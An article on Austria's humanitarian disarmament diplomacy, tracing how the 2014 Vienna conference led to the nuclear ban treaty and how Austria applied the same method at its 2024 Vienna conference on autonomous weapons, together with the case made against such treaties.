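# Austria's humanitarian disarmament diplomacy and the 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons

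## How the 2014 Vienna conference led to the nuclear ban treaty

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to arms control in which states base rules about a weapon on the harm it does to people rather than on the military balance between states. Austria, a neutral country without nuclear weapons, has been one of its most active practitioners. In the 2010s Austrian diplomats helped apply this approach to nuclear weapons, which led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear ban treaty), which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Since 2021 Austrian diplomats have applied the approach to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Austria hosted an international conference on these weapons in Vienna in April 2024 and has led the UN General Assembly's resolutions on them since 2023. It has largely followed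 the procedure that it and its partners worked out for nuclear weapons.

### The models, and two kinds of forum

The nuclear ban treaty had two models, the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. By the mid-1990s surgeons, deminers and the International Committee of the Red Cross had documented what antipersonnel mines did to civilians long after wars had ended. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 Geneva framework treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, agreed only to tighten the limits on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, and they signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets that often fail to explode on impact, and states concluded that treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia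 and China have joined neither treaty, but most other countries have joined at least the first. In *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley (2017) counted 162 parties to the landmine treaty and 102 to the cluster munition treaty.

The promoters of both treaties left the CCW because it works by consensus, which in effect gives every participating state a veto. The rule covers both the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and the five-yearly Review Conference, which can give the group a new mandate. Consensus helps keep the main military powers involved, since they know that nothing can pass against their will, but it also lets one government stop all the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon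 states and commits its parties to pursue nuclear disarmament, also runs its review conferences by consensus. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, records that three of them in a row, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed text.

The UN General Assembly decides on disarmament resolutions by majority vote. Drafts go first to its First Committee, which handles all questions of disarmament and international security under the UN Charter, as Rauf explains in *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control*. The committee votes on a draft, also by majority, before the full Assembly does. An Assembly resolution cannot force any state to disarm, but the Assembly can set up a working group or convene a treaty conference under its own rules. No single government can block a text at such a conference, though the majority cannot bind the minority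 because a treaty obliges only the states that join it.

### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

The campaign that applied this approach to nuclear weapons, later known as the humanitarian initiative, began with a statement at the 2010 NPT review conference. All parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, recorded their "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Norway took up this concern and invited governments to Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013 to hear experts on what a nuclear explosion would do. Delegations from 127 states attended. The Norwegian chair closed with a chair's summary, which the host issues on its own responsibility without negotiating the text with participants. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies includes it in *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The main finding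 was that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear detonation, and that it might be impossible ever to build the capacity to do so.

Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014, and 146 states attended. Speakers broadened the discussion to include the economy, food security and the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. In a text that none of the delegations had negotiated, the Mexican chair gave the opinion that states and civil society should commit to new international standards "through a legally binding instrument", and that it was time for a diplomatic process with a timeframe and a suitable forum.

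Austria offered at Nayarit to host the next meeting. Its diplomats took care to present the series as supporting the NPT rather than competing with it. *Addressing the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons* (2014), an Austrian working paper for an NPT preparatory meeting that April, traced the subject to the treaty's preamble, which opens with the devastation of a nuclear war, and described the conferences as a way to carry out commitments that every party had already accepted.

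The Vienna conference met in the Hofburg Palace on 8 and 9 December 2014, with delegations from 158 states. Two of the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States and the United Kingdom, attended for the first time, according to Reif (2015), in *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*. An unofficial representative came from China. India and Pakistan, which hold nuclear weapons outside the NPT, attended, as they had the two earlier meetings. The US delegation told the conference it had come to listen and that the United States did not support a ban, a broader nuclear weapons convention or a fixed timetable for elimination.

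The Oslo and Nayarit conferences had dealt mainly with the effects of a nuclear explosion. The Austrian organisers widened the programme to cover how likely an explosion is, what help could reach the victims, and how existing international law applies. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki testified, as did people who had lived through nuclear tests in Australia, Kazakhstan, the Marshall Islands and the United States. Experts presented data on health, climate, agriculture and migration, and on how human error, cyberattacks or high alert levels might lead to a detonation. Legal specialists reviewed environmental and health law as well as the law of armed conflict. Most of the later diplomacy relied on their finding that no comprehensive legal norm universally prohibits the possession, transfer, production and use of nuclear weapons, whereas biological and chemical weapons each have a treaty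 that does this.

During the two-day conference, 44 states, a little over a quarter of those present, called for a prohibition on nuclear weapons. *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons* (2014), a press release from the British campaign group Article 36, lists them. The list includes Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland, but no NATO members.

### One conference, two texts

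Alexander Kmentt, then director for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation in the Austrian foreign ministry, chaired the conference and delivered its summary. Austria presented the written version, *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), under its "sole responsibility". Kmentt did not repeat Mexico's call for a treaty process. After the factual findings, the summary records that many delegations supported negotiating a new instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons. A number of others wanted the security environment taken into account and preferred a step-by-step approach, beginning with the nuclear test ban treaty's entry into force and a treaty to end the production of fissile material.

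Austria then delivered a separate text, the Austrian Pledge. Speaking "solely in her national capacity, and without binding any other participant", Austria (2014) said it wished to go beyond the summary. It called on all NPT parties to take steps to "fill the legal gap" on banning and eliminating nuclear arms, and promised to cooperate with states, the Red Cross, parliamentarians and civil society in efforts to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them.

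Keeping the pledge separate from the summary made both texts harder to challenge. If Austria had written a demand for a ban into the summary, the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies could have protested that the host was attributing to the meeting a conclusion they had rejected there. Instead, they had little to contest in the summary's account of their own position, and no standing to amend a promise Austria made about its own conduct. The pledge also built on the summary's finding that no comprehensive prohibition existed. Austria called this absence a "legal gap", which implied that somebody ought to close it.

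The pledge does not mention a new treaty, but Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley call it "a thinly veiled call" for a process towards one, and campaigners read it that way on the day. Beatrice Fihn, the director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of several hundred organisations, urged every state committed to disarmament to join it. Kmentt was more guarded in public. Two weeks after the conference, he told Reif that no country had offered to host a fourth meeting and that Austria's objective was progress at the 2015 NPT review conference. With no further conference in view, the pledge was the way to carry the initiative forward.

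### From a national promise to a list of states

To let other states join Austria's pledge, its opening words about Austria's national capacity were replaced with "We, the States supporting and/or endorsing this pledge", in the version on *Humanitarian pledge on nuclear disarmament, signed by 108 countries*, a page from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. In April 2015, Austria submitted the Vienna results and its pledge to the review conference as a working paper. Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014* notes that by May the pledge had become the Humanitarian Pledge because of the growing number of endorsements.

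More than 100 states had endorsed the pledge when the review conference closed that month, and 114 had by late August, when Austria sent the text to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. Supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it as a resolution on 7 December 2015 by 139 votes to 29, with 17 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Humanitarian pledge for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons*, 2015). The 139 votes are not quite comparable with the 114 endorsements, because voting for a resolution commits a government to less than endorsing a pledge does.

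More states signed joint statements of concern about the effects of nuclear weapons than endorsed the pledge. Groups of states had read out such statements since 2012, and Ritchie and colleagues trace the growth from 34 signatories in October 2012 to 80 the next spring, 125 in October 2013 and 155 a year after that. Austria delivered the largest, for 159 states, in April 2015. The statements did not call for new law, so Denmark, Iceland, Japan and Norway, which all rely on American nuclear protection, could sign. Eighteen months after the Austrian statement, all four voted against negotiating a ban. Endorsement of the pledge better predicted support for a treaty. It had 114 endorsers in August 2015, and 113 states voted for the negotiating mandate in December 2016, though they may not all have been the same states.

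### The votes of 2015 to 2017

The 2015 review conference failed, ostensibly over the Middle East. On the day the General Assembly adopted the pledge, it also created an open-ended working group to consider what legal measures a world without nuclear weapons would need. The group was a temporary body open to all UN members, and Austria was one of its 22 sponsors. It met in Geneva for up to 15 working days in 2016, chaired by Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand, and no nuclear-armed state attended.

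Delegates compared four routes. A comprehensive convention, with detailed rules for dismantling and verification, would need all the nuclear-armed states to take part from the outset. A framework agreement would set key prohibitions and leave the rest to later protocols. Under the "building blocks" approach, which NATO members and other US allies favoured, states would take a series of partial steps and delay talks on a final convention until every state thought the goal achievable. A plain ban treaty would contain the basic prohibitions, leave elimination and verification for later, and need no nuclear-armed state at the start. This last feature was decisive for the countries present. Kmentt (2021) later explained the choice in similar terms in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, calling a prohibition "the one concrete action that non-nuclear-weapon states were able to effect themselves".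 US and Australian diplomats objected throughout that such a treaty would remove no weapons.

On the group's last day, 19 August, delegates expected to adopt a compromise report without a vote, but Australia, which opposed a ban, demanded a vote. According to Rauf, this ended the prospect of a compromise, so Guatemala moved an amendment to make the report an unequivocal recommendation to negotiate a ban in 2017, and the majority carried it. The amended text was stronger than the one the ban's supporters had been ready to accept. It passed by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions according to Rauf and 19 according to Ritchie and colleagues.

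Austria's foreign minister, Sebastian Kurz, told the General Assembly on 21 September 2016 that Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa would put forward a resolution to open negotiations. The group spanned four continents and included South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and given them up. The draft left the treaty's contents open. Thomas Hajnoczi, Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva and its main spokesman on the resolution, told Reif (2016), in *UN Weighs Nuclear Weapons Ban Talks*, that the sponsors did not want to prejudge other countries' views on what it should cover. In the First Committee, Hajnoczi answered the complaint that a ban without the nuclear powers was unrealistic. "No similar legally-binding instrument has started with universality", he said, so nobody could expect it of this one.

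The United States urged its NATO allies to vote against the draft rather than abstain, according to a leaked paper reported in Reif's *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (2016). All of them voted against it except the Netherlands, which abstained after its parliament had pressed the government to support the talks. The committee approved the draft on 27 October by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Among the nuclear-armed states, North Korea voted in favour; China, India and Pakistan abstained; and the other five voted against. The full Assembly approved the draft on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions, according to Peace and Health Blog's *taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2026).

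The conference met in New York in March and again in June and July 2017, with Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presiding. All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed away. The provisional rules required delegates to make their best efforts to reach consensus but allowed a vote if they failed, unlike in the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision. On the last day, 7 July, the Netherlands called for a vote, and the treaty passed by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands opposed and Singapore abstaining.

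Each party to the treaty undertakes never to develop, test, produce, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty needed 50 ratifications and entered into force on 22 January 2021. Austria then hosted the first meeting of the parties in Vienna from 21 to 23 June 2022, and held another conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons the day before. The parties elected Kmentt, who was again in charge of disarmament at the foreign ministry, as their president (United Nations, 2022). Eighty-three countries took part, including observers, and the parties unanimously adopted a political declaration and an action plan. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, credits Austria with a key role in the process that led to the 2017 negotiations.

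### The method as a sequence

Set out as a procedure, what Austria and its partners did has six steps, none of which requires the consent of a state that owns the weapon:

1. Gather evidence of what the weapon does to people, from survivors, scientists, relief organisations and lawyers.
2. Convene a conference open to all states, with the Red Cross and campaign groups in the room.
3. Summarise the discussion on the host's own responsibility, including the views of those who oppose a treaty.
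4. Pledge, as a single country, to act on the findings.
5. Collect endorsements from other governments until a majority looks attainable.
6. Move to a forum that votes, and ask it for a mandate to negotiate.

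## Austria's case for a treaty on autonomous weapons, made at Vienna in 2021 and 2024

Austria began to apply this sequence to autonomous weapons in September 2021. Survivors and decades of medical research had shown what nuclear weapons do to people, but there was almost no such evidence about autonomous weapons. Even in April 2024, *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference* (2024) called reports of their use in current wars "difficult to verify definitively". Austria's case therefore rests mostly on what would happen to the law, moral responsibility and international stability if these weapons came into general use.

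### The online conference of September 2021

The Austrian foreign ministry held an online conference, "Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems", on 15 and 16 September 2021. It took place three months before a CCW Review Conference, with the stated aim of contributing to the work of the CCW's expert group. *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) reports that Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg hoped it would be a first step towards a treaty. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, also wanted binding rules but was ready to give the CCW every opportunity. Belgium, which then chaired the expert group, said in a video message that the CCW was the right forum.

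Three expert panels followed, on international law, ethics and human dignity, and peace and security. The official *Programme* (2021) lists twelve panellists, none representing a foreign government. On the ethics panel, Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian military academy described simulations in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot because it was more aggressive, and argued that people must be able to intervene in a machine's operations at any time. Liz O'Sullivan, head of the technology company Parity, said that nobody can fully remove bias from AI systems. She had left an earlier employer that would not rule out building weapons. On the security panel, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, cited the institute's own surveys, in which 74 per cent of researchers opposed such weapons.

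Wanda Muñoz, a disarmament consultant from a Latin American campaign network, urged like-minded countries to start a process outside the CCW if its members could not agree on a treaty. The CCW's Review Conference in December 2021 gave the expert group no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### Why human control matters

Austria gave its fullest account of its position in a written submission to the UN Secretary-General in spring 2024. In it, Austria rejected the UN's qualifier "lethal" for autonomous weapons because the law of armed conflict protects civilians from injury as well as death.

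The legal argument begins with the fact that international humanitarian law places its duties on people. A commander must distinguish civilians from military targets and must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Spoljaric asked how anyone can judge whether harm would be excessive without knowing exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, or where, or when. Not knowing this also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Austria holds that accountability cannot pass to an algorithm, and that those who authorise force must be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat in Geneva, added a practical difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), an article for the journal Ethik und Militär. Governments must review the legality of new weapons, but it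 is unclear how their lawyers could review a system that is still learning.

Better engineering could in principle answer part of this argument by making the machines more predictable, but it would not answer the ethical objection. Bilgeri writes that many states think delegating life-and-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line, and he rejects a utilitarian view of the question. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who now funds and promotes work on the dangers of AI, went further at Vienna in 2024. In a speech quoted by DailyAI (2024), he said that even weapons that could perfectly tell one human from another would make genocide and targeted killings "significantly easier".

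Austrian diplomats connect the ethical argument to law through the Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, which keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. The clause may be too weak to support a ban by itself. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a researcher on the 2021 legal panel, acknowledged that it might not place direct obligations on states, though lawyers can use it to interpret other rules.

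On security, the political scientist Frank Sauer told the 2021 conference about the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy's military advisers urged air strikes and he stalled for time. Weapons that react at machine speed would leave no time to stall. Sauer added that people also make mistakes, but they do not all make the same one at the same moment. In its submission, Austria also warned of an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) told a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments that manufacturers will sell these weapons fairly cheaply, so countries that never develop any will still face the consequences. Those countries therefore have their own reason to want a treaty.

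### Why Austria thinks existing law is not enough

Austria accepts that international law already covers autonomous weapons in full. In *LAWS informal consultations* (2025), its remarks to a UN meeting, it described any weapon that cannot comply with the law as already prohibited. But it argued that states need additional law to clarify how rules "designed for humans" apply to machines.

On the 2021 legal panel, Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, had addressed what a treaty would add if the worst systems are already illegal. He argued in *International law and safeguarding human control* (2021) that states created the CCW because general rules did not deal adequately with particular weapons, and that its protocols do more than repeat those rules. He also pointed to the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions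 made by automated processing alone. EU governments had therefore accepted, at least in civilian life, that automated decisions need a specific legal response.

Moyes's more important argument was that autonomous weapons could erode the existing law, which relies on a commander to judge each attack on its circumstances. If a weapon may roam over a wide area for days, the commander can know little about those circumstances, and governments will tend to read the rules more and more loosely to keep the weapon lawful. New limits on area and duration would protect the existing rules.

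Austria also wants the new rules to draw on human rights law and international criminal law, because it thinks the weapons are highly likely to appear outside armed conflict. Much of the technology has civilian uses, and private companies do much of the design. Bilgeri thinks voluntary commitments would not be enough, because they would not stop governments from "pushing the boundaries further".

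### Two prohibitions, and limits on the rest

Austria proposes what diplomats call a two-tier approach. In the first tier, states would prohibit two kinds of system:

- those whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or sufficiently control;
- those that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience.

The second tier would regulate all other autonomous weapons to ensure "meaningful human control". For Austria, this means that the user must understand how the weapon functions and assess the setting in which it will operate. Based on this, the user must limit how long the weapon runs, the area it covers, how many times it may attack and what kinds of target it may engage. Developers and armed forces must check these conditions again whenever the system changes, including when they alter its training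 data. Austria would add rules on data quality, cybersecurity and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The first of the two prohibitions makes explicit what Austria believes the law already forbids, while the second would be largely new. Moyes, who favours a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, told the 2021 conference that existing rules do not directly require one, and defended it on moral and precautionary grounds. Spoljaric asked for the same ban in 2024. Austria's proposal covers only attacks on people carried out "in a manner that violates" their dignity, and governments could disagree about which attacks those are. The narrower wording may make the proposal easier to accept, but negotiators would still have to settle the most contested point.

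Austria's proposal is also broad enough to cover missile-defence systems that fire automatically. According to the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), several governments asked to exclude such systems on the grounds that armed forces had used them for decades without legal controversy. Under the Austrian scheme, they would probably fall into the second tier, and their owners could keep them. The written proposal does not call for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, although Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024) attributes that demand to Schallenberg. An Austrian speaker at the Internet Governance Forum's session *The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weopon Systems* (2024) also said that the aim was strictly regulated use, not a total ban.

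### Why the rules should come first

Austria wants autonomous weapons regulated before they are widely used. Bilgeri argues that once the most advanced countries have built their arsenals, everyone else will face "a fait accompli" and a patchwork of national policies. In its submission, Austria therefore backed the joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross president to conclude a treaty by 2026, and warned that further delay would reduce the treaty's effect.

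Bilgeri concedes that such weapons, or at least their preliminary stages, already exist, so the rules could no longer come before the technology. They might still prevent the routine use of machines to select and kill people. Moyes made this distinction in 2021, when he said that sentry guns able to fire at people automatically were readily available, but that states had not adopted automated killing and should continue to refuse it. The argument weakens as states' practice changes. By April 2026 Kmentt was describing autonomous weapons as "a reality", and when Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call that year, they warned that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans.

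### "Humanity at the Crossroads", 29–30 April 2024

By 2024 Austria had the support of General Assembly resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on these weapons. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone had held regional conferences on the subject. Austria then invited all governments to the Hofburg, where it had held the nuclear conference ten years earlier. More than 1,000 people came, including delegates from 144 states. The foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke, and Pope Francis sent a message, as he had in 2014. The day before, campaigners and the Austrian Red Cross held a forum in partnership with the government, according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*.

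Schallenberg opened with the line that most press reports repeated: "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" (as quoted in Stop Killer Robots, *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, 2024). J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, which were used before governments had agreed on rules for them. Schallenberg wanted ministers to act while they still could, and complained that "technology is moving ahead with racing speed, while politics is lagging behind".

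Tallinn warned in his keynote speech that errors by autonomous weapons could start wars. Spoljaric answered the objection that some powers would not join a treaty. She said that states had adopted seven new treaties on the law of war in three decades, and that these had influenced government policy and the arms industry worldwide even though some states had not ratified them.

Four expert panels covered the changing shape of conflict, human control and accountability under the law, human dignity and the ethics of algorithms, and future relations between people and technology. Officials from the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica each moderated a panel with an Austrian colleague. No panel was devoted to victims' testimony, and the speakers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) are ministers,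 lawyers, military analysts, ethicists and technologists.

The main military powers took part more fully than in 2014. The United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Pakistan all made statements, but India and Israel are not on the list of speakers. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and Turkey considered the CCW the most appropriate forum for further talks. Most others, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa, supported negotiations on a treaty.

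Klare does not describe the Russian, Chinese or French statements. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) includes the position China took in writing that spring. China wanted the subject kept in the CCW and decided by consensus, though it favoured prohibiting a category of "unacceptable" weapons.

Speakers also disagreed about whether the CCW could still produce anything. Tallinn called it "completely paralysed". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired its expert group, said in *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference* that he could not work miracles but remained optimistic. He reminded the audience that the important actors were participating actively in Geneva.

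### The 2024 chair's summary

Kmentt read out the chair's summary at the end of the second day, and the United Nations report reproduces it in full. The summary's points "represent exclusively the Conference Chair's Summary", without prejudice to the positions of states or anyone else, so the participants neither negotiated nor adopted it.

In the summary, the chair reported "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable", and regulate the others. The chair did not specify whose views had converged or which weapons are ethically unacceptable. Governments can agree on a category more easily while each can decide for itself which weapons belong in it. The chair described the targeting of people only as "a most pressing ethical issue".

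The written views sent to the Secretary-General allow a rough check of the chair's claim of convergence. Automated Decision Research, which monitors national positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted 58 submissions from states and international bodies by August 2024. Of these, 47 supported some kind of prohibition or regulation, and 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding treaty. The claim therefore holds up fairly well on the general structure, at least among those who made submissions, but fewer clearly backed a treaty.

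The last sentence affirms "our strong commitment to work with urgency" with all interested parties for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". Given the disclaimer, "our" can only mean Austria and any state that chose to join it, but some newspapers took it to mean everyone present. Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, for example, attributed the commitment to "the group".

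The chair invited states to "associate themselves with this Summary". The Secretary-General's report, published in July, listed 20 that had done so, including Austria and three NATO members (Albania, Belgium and Hungary). Automated Decision Research counted 32 in August, less than a quarter of the states that had attended. Brazil, Germany, Mexico and South Africa had all spoken in favour of treaty negotiations but were not among the first 20.

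### What Austria kept from 2014 and what it left out

Austria kept the 2014 conference's open format, the prominent role for the Red Cross and campaigners, the summary issued on the host's own responsibility, and the plan to take the result to a UN forum. It left out the separate national pledge. Rebecca Johnson of the Acronym Institute wrote in 2014 that a summary was expected and that few people thought Austria would go beyond it. In 2024 Austria again planned a summary, and had announced in the provisional programme that it would send this text to the Secretary-General (Austria, 2024). It put its commitment in the summary rather than in a second document, and asked others to endorse the summary.

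It probably had less need of a pledge than in 2014, because resolution 78/241 had already put autonomous weapons on the General Assembly's agenda.

One drawback of combining the texts was that the 2024 summary left out the opponents' views, which Austria had included in its 2014 summary. The 2024 text calls the Geneva talks valuable, but omits the view that existing law is sufficient, which in den Bosch had reported to the conference. It also omits the preference of the United States and its allies for keeping the subject in the CCW. In this respect it is closer to the Mexican chair's text at Nayarit than to Austria's 2014 summary, and governments that opposed a treaty had better grounds to object that it did not reflect the discussion.

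The aims also differed. In 2014 Austria pledged to work for the elimination of nuclear weapons, an aim no country could meet while keeping its arsenal. The 2024 commitment is to "regulate" autonomous weapons. A military power could join a two-tier treaty and keep many of its autonomous systems if it accepted limits on their use.

Thirty-two governments had endorsed the 2024 summary after roughly four months, compared with more than 100 for the nuclear pledge within about five. The summary did not become a list of committed states as the pledge had, but this does not show that support for a treaty was weaker. Article 36 counted over 110 states that had spoken in favour of one by the time of the conference.

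A text closer to the 2014 pledge appeared later in the year, at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* commits each government and national Red Cross or Red Crescent society that signs it to keep working "with urgency" for an international legal instrument, in nearly the same words as the Vienna summary.

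## The case against treaties made without the military powers

Most governments that opposed the nuclear ban treaty accepted the evidence behind it. Britain's ambassador in Vienna, Susan le Jeune d'Allegeershecque, told the 2014 conference that any use of nuclear weapons could be devastating, and that this was not new. "The question is what conclusions we draw", she said (*UK intervention at the Vienna Conference*, 2014). Her government and its allies concluded that a ban would make the world less safe and would not remove any weapons. Critics of a treaty on autonomous weapons also argue that the nuclear model does not suit these weapons.

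### Deterrence and the NPT

The security objection rests on deterrence, the idea that a nuclear-armed state is safe from attack because its enemies fear retaliation. If public pressure led one side to disarm while the other kept its weapons, only the disarmed side would have to fear a nuclear attack. Le Jeune d'Allegeershecque therefore warned that a "declaratory ban", without enough trust and verification behind it, "would jeopardise strategic stability". In December 2020, a month before the ban treaty took effect, NATO likewise said the world would be no safer if the states that challenge the international order had nuclear weapons and NATO had none.

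Public pressure falls unevenly. In *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2021 study for the London institute Chatham House, Steven Hill reports frustration in NATO circles that campaigners concentrate on Western democracies. ICAN then listed partner organisations in 103 countries, but it had only two partners in Russia, two in China, and none in North Korea or Iran. This is hardly the campaigners' fault, but it supports the critics' point that stigma works best on governments that answer to voters.

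Kmentt answered in an e-mail to Reif after the conference that the lack of any adequate relief after a nuclear explosion made it "untenable" to insist that the weapons were necessary for security. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had told the conference in a message that possessing nuclear weapons "does not prevent international disputes from occurring, but it makes conflicts more ..." (Jacobson and Bradley, 2014, *U.S. Attends Humanitarian Impact Conference*).

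This reply depends on a comparison that the experts at the Vienna conference did not make. They described what would happen if deterrence failed, but the critics asked how much more often countries would go to war without it. Seth Baum (2015), a researcher on global catastrophic risks who supported Austria's pledge, saw "some truth" in the complaint that the initiative neglected the reasons not to rush disarmament. He accepted that relying less on nuclear weapons could make conventional war more likely. The historical record cannot settle the matter, because either deterrence or luck could explain the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

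The critics' alternative was to disarm step by step. Robert Wood (2014), in *UNGA First Committee Thematic Discussion on Nuclear Weapons*, said that the United States had cut its stockpile by 85 per cent from its 1967 peak. He also cited the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, and an agreement under which each country would dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Le Jeune d'Allegeershecque said that Britain had reduced its stockpile from about 460 warheads and would reach 180 by the mid-2020s.

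Most of these steps have since stopped or been reversed. Russia suspended the plutonium agreement in 2016. Britain abandoned its target in March 2021 and raised its ceiling to 260 warheads. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026).

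Critics of the ban can fairly say that they always made further cuts conditional. The American envoy at Vienna, Adam Scheinman, said such cuts needed a "willing partner and conducive strategic environment", and Russia had not taken up President Obama's 2013 offer to go up to a third below New START levels. But this means the step-by-step approach offers little when relations are bad. Hill, who thinks NATO should go on opposing the ban, warns that other countries could come to see its position as a "veiled attempt to preserve the status quo". He points out that governments have agreed on arms control in difficult periods before. The ban's supporters argue that conditions will never be wholly favourable, and that disarmament can itself improve them.

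The security objection also concerns the NPT. Australia's delegates said at Vienna that disarmament depended on "engaging, not alienating" the states that would have to disarm, and NATO called the nuclear ban treaty "at odds with the existing non-proliferation and disarmament architecture". Some lawyers saw a conflict because the ban's Article 18 protects a party's obligations under earlier agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty", which they read as placing the NPT below the ban. A Swiss government report of 2018 found no legal conflict between the ban and the NPT.

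Hill thinks the real worry is political, because a government might join the ban for the prestige and treat it as a substitute for the NPT while avoiding stronger inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The ban treaty requires its parties to have a basic inspection agreement with the agency but not the more intrusive Additional Protocol, which the NPT does not require either.

There is little sign so far that the ban treaty has damaged the NPT. Three successive NPT review conferences have failed, but the first took place two years before the ban treaty existed. The second, in 2022, broke down because Russia objected to wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, according to Grosswald's *11th NPT Review Conference at UN Headquarters; First After New START Expiry* (2026). Campaigners blame the division on the nuclear-weapon states. In ICAN's *NGO Statement* (2026),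 its European partners pointed to those states' duty under the NPT to negotiate disarmament, which the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996.

### Whether a ban can work on states that reject it

NATO objected in 2020 that the ban treaty had no rigorous verification and no nuclear-armed signatory, and would therefore not eliminate a single warhead. Wood had argued in 2014 that new UN bodies "would fare no better" than the old ones, because governments would have the same political disputes in any forum. He wrongly expected another deadlock, but the majority was able to produce a treaty because the states on the other side of those disputes stayed away.

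The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 52 parties when it took effect in January 2021. By its first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, it had 75, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified. Together these countries make up just over half the world's states, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons and welcomed the treaty, acknowledged in 2021 that no party possessed nuclear weapons or relied on them.

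Treaties made without the military powers have had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the NPT review conference that the total was expected to grow. In April, NATO (2026) told the conference that China would build eight more warheads before the meeting ended.

The treaty's supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to sign at first. Kmentt valued the ban as a step other countries could take without them, and Baum wrote that it would put pressure on nuclear-armed states even if they did not sign. The theory is that a ban stigmatizes the weapon, which slowly changes what allies will host, investors will fund and voters will accept.

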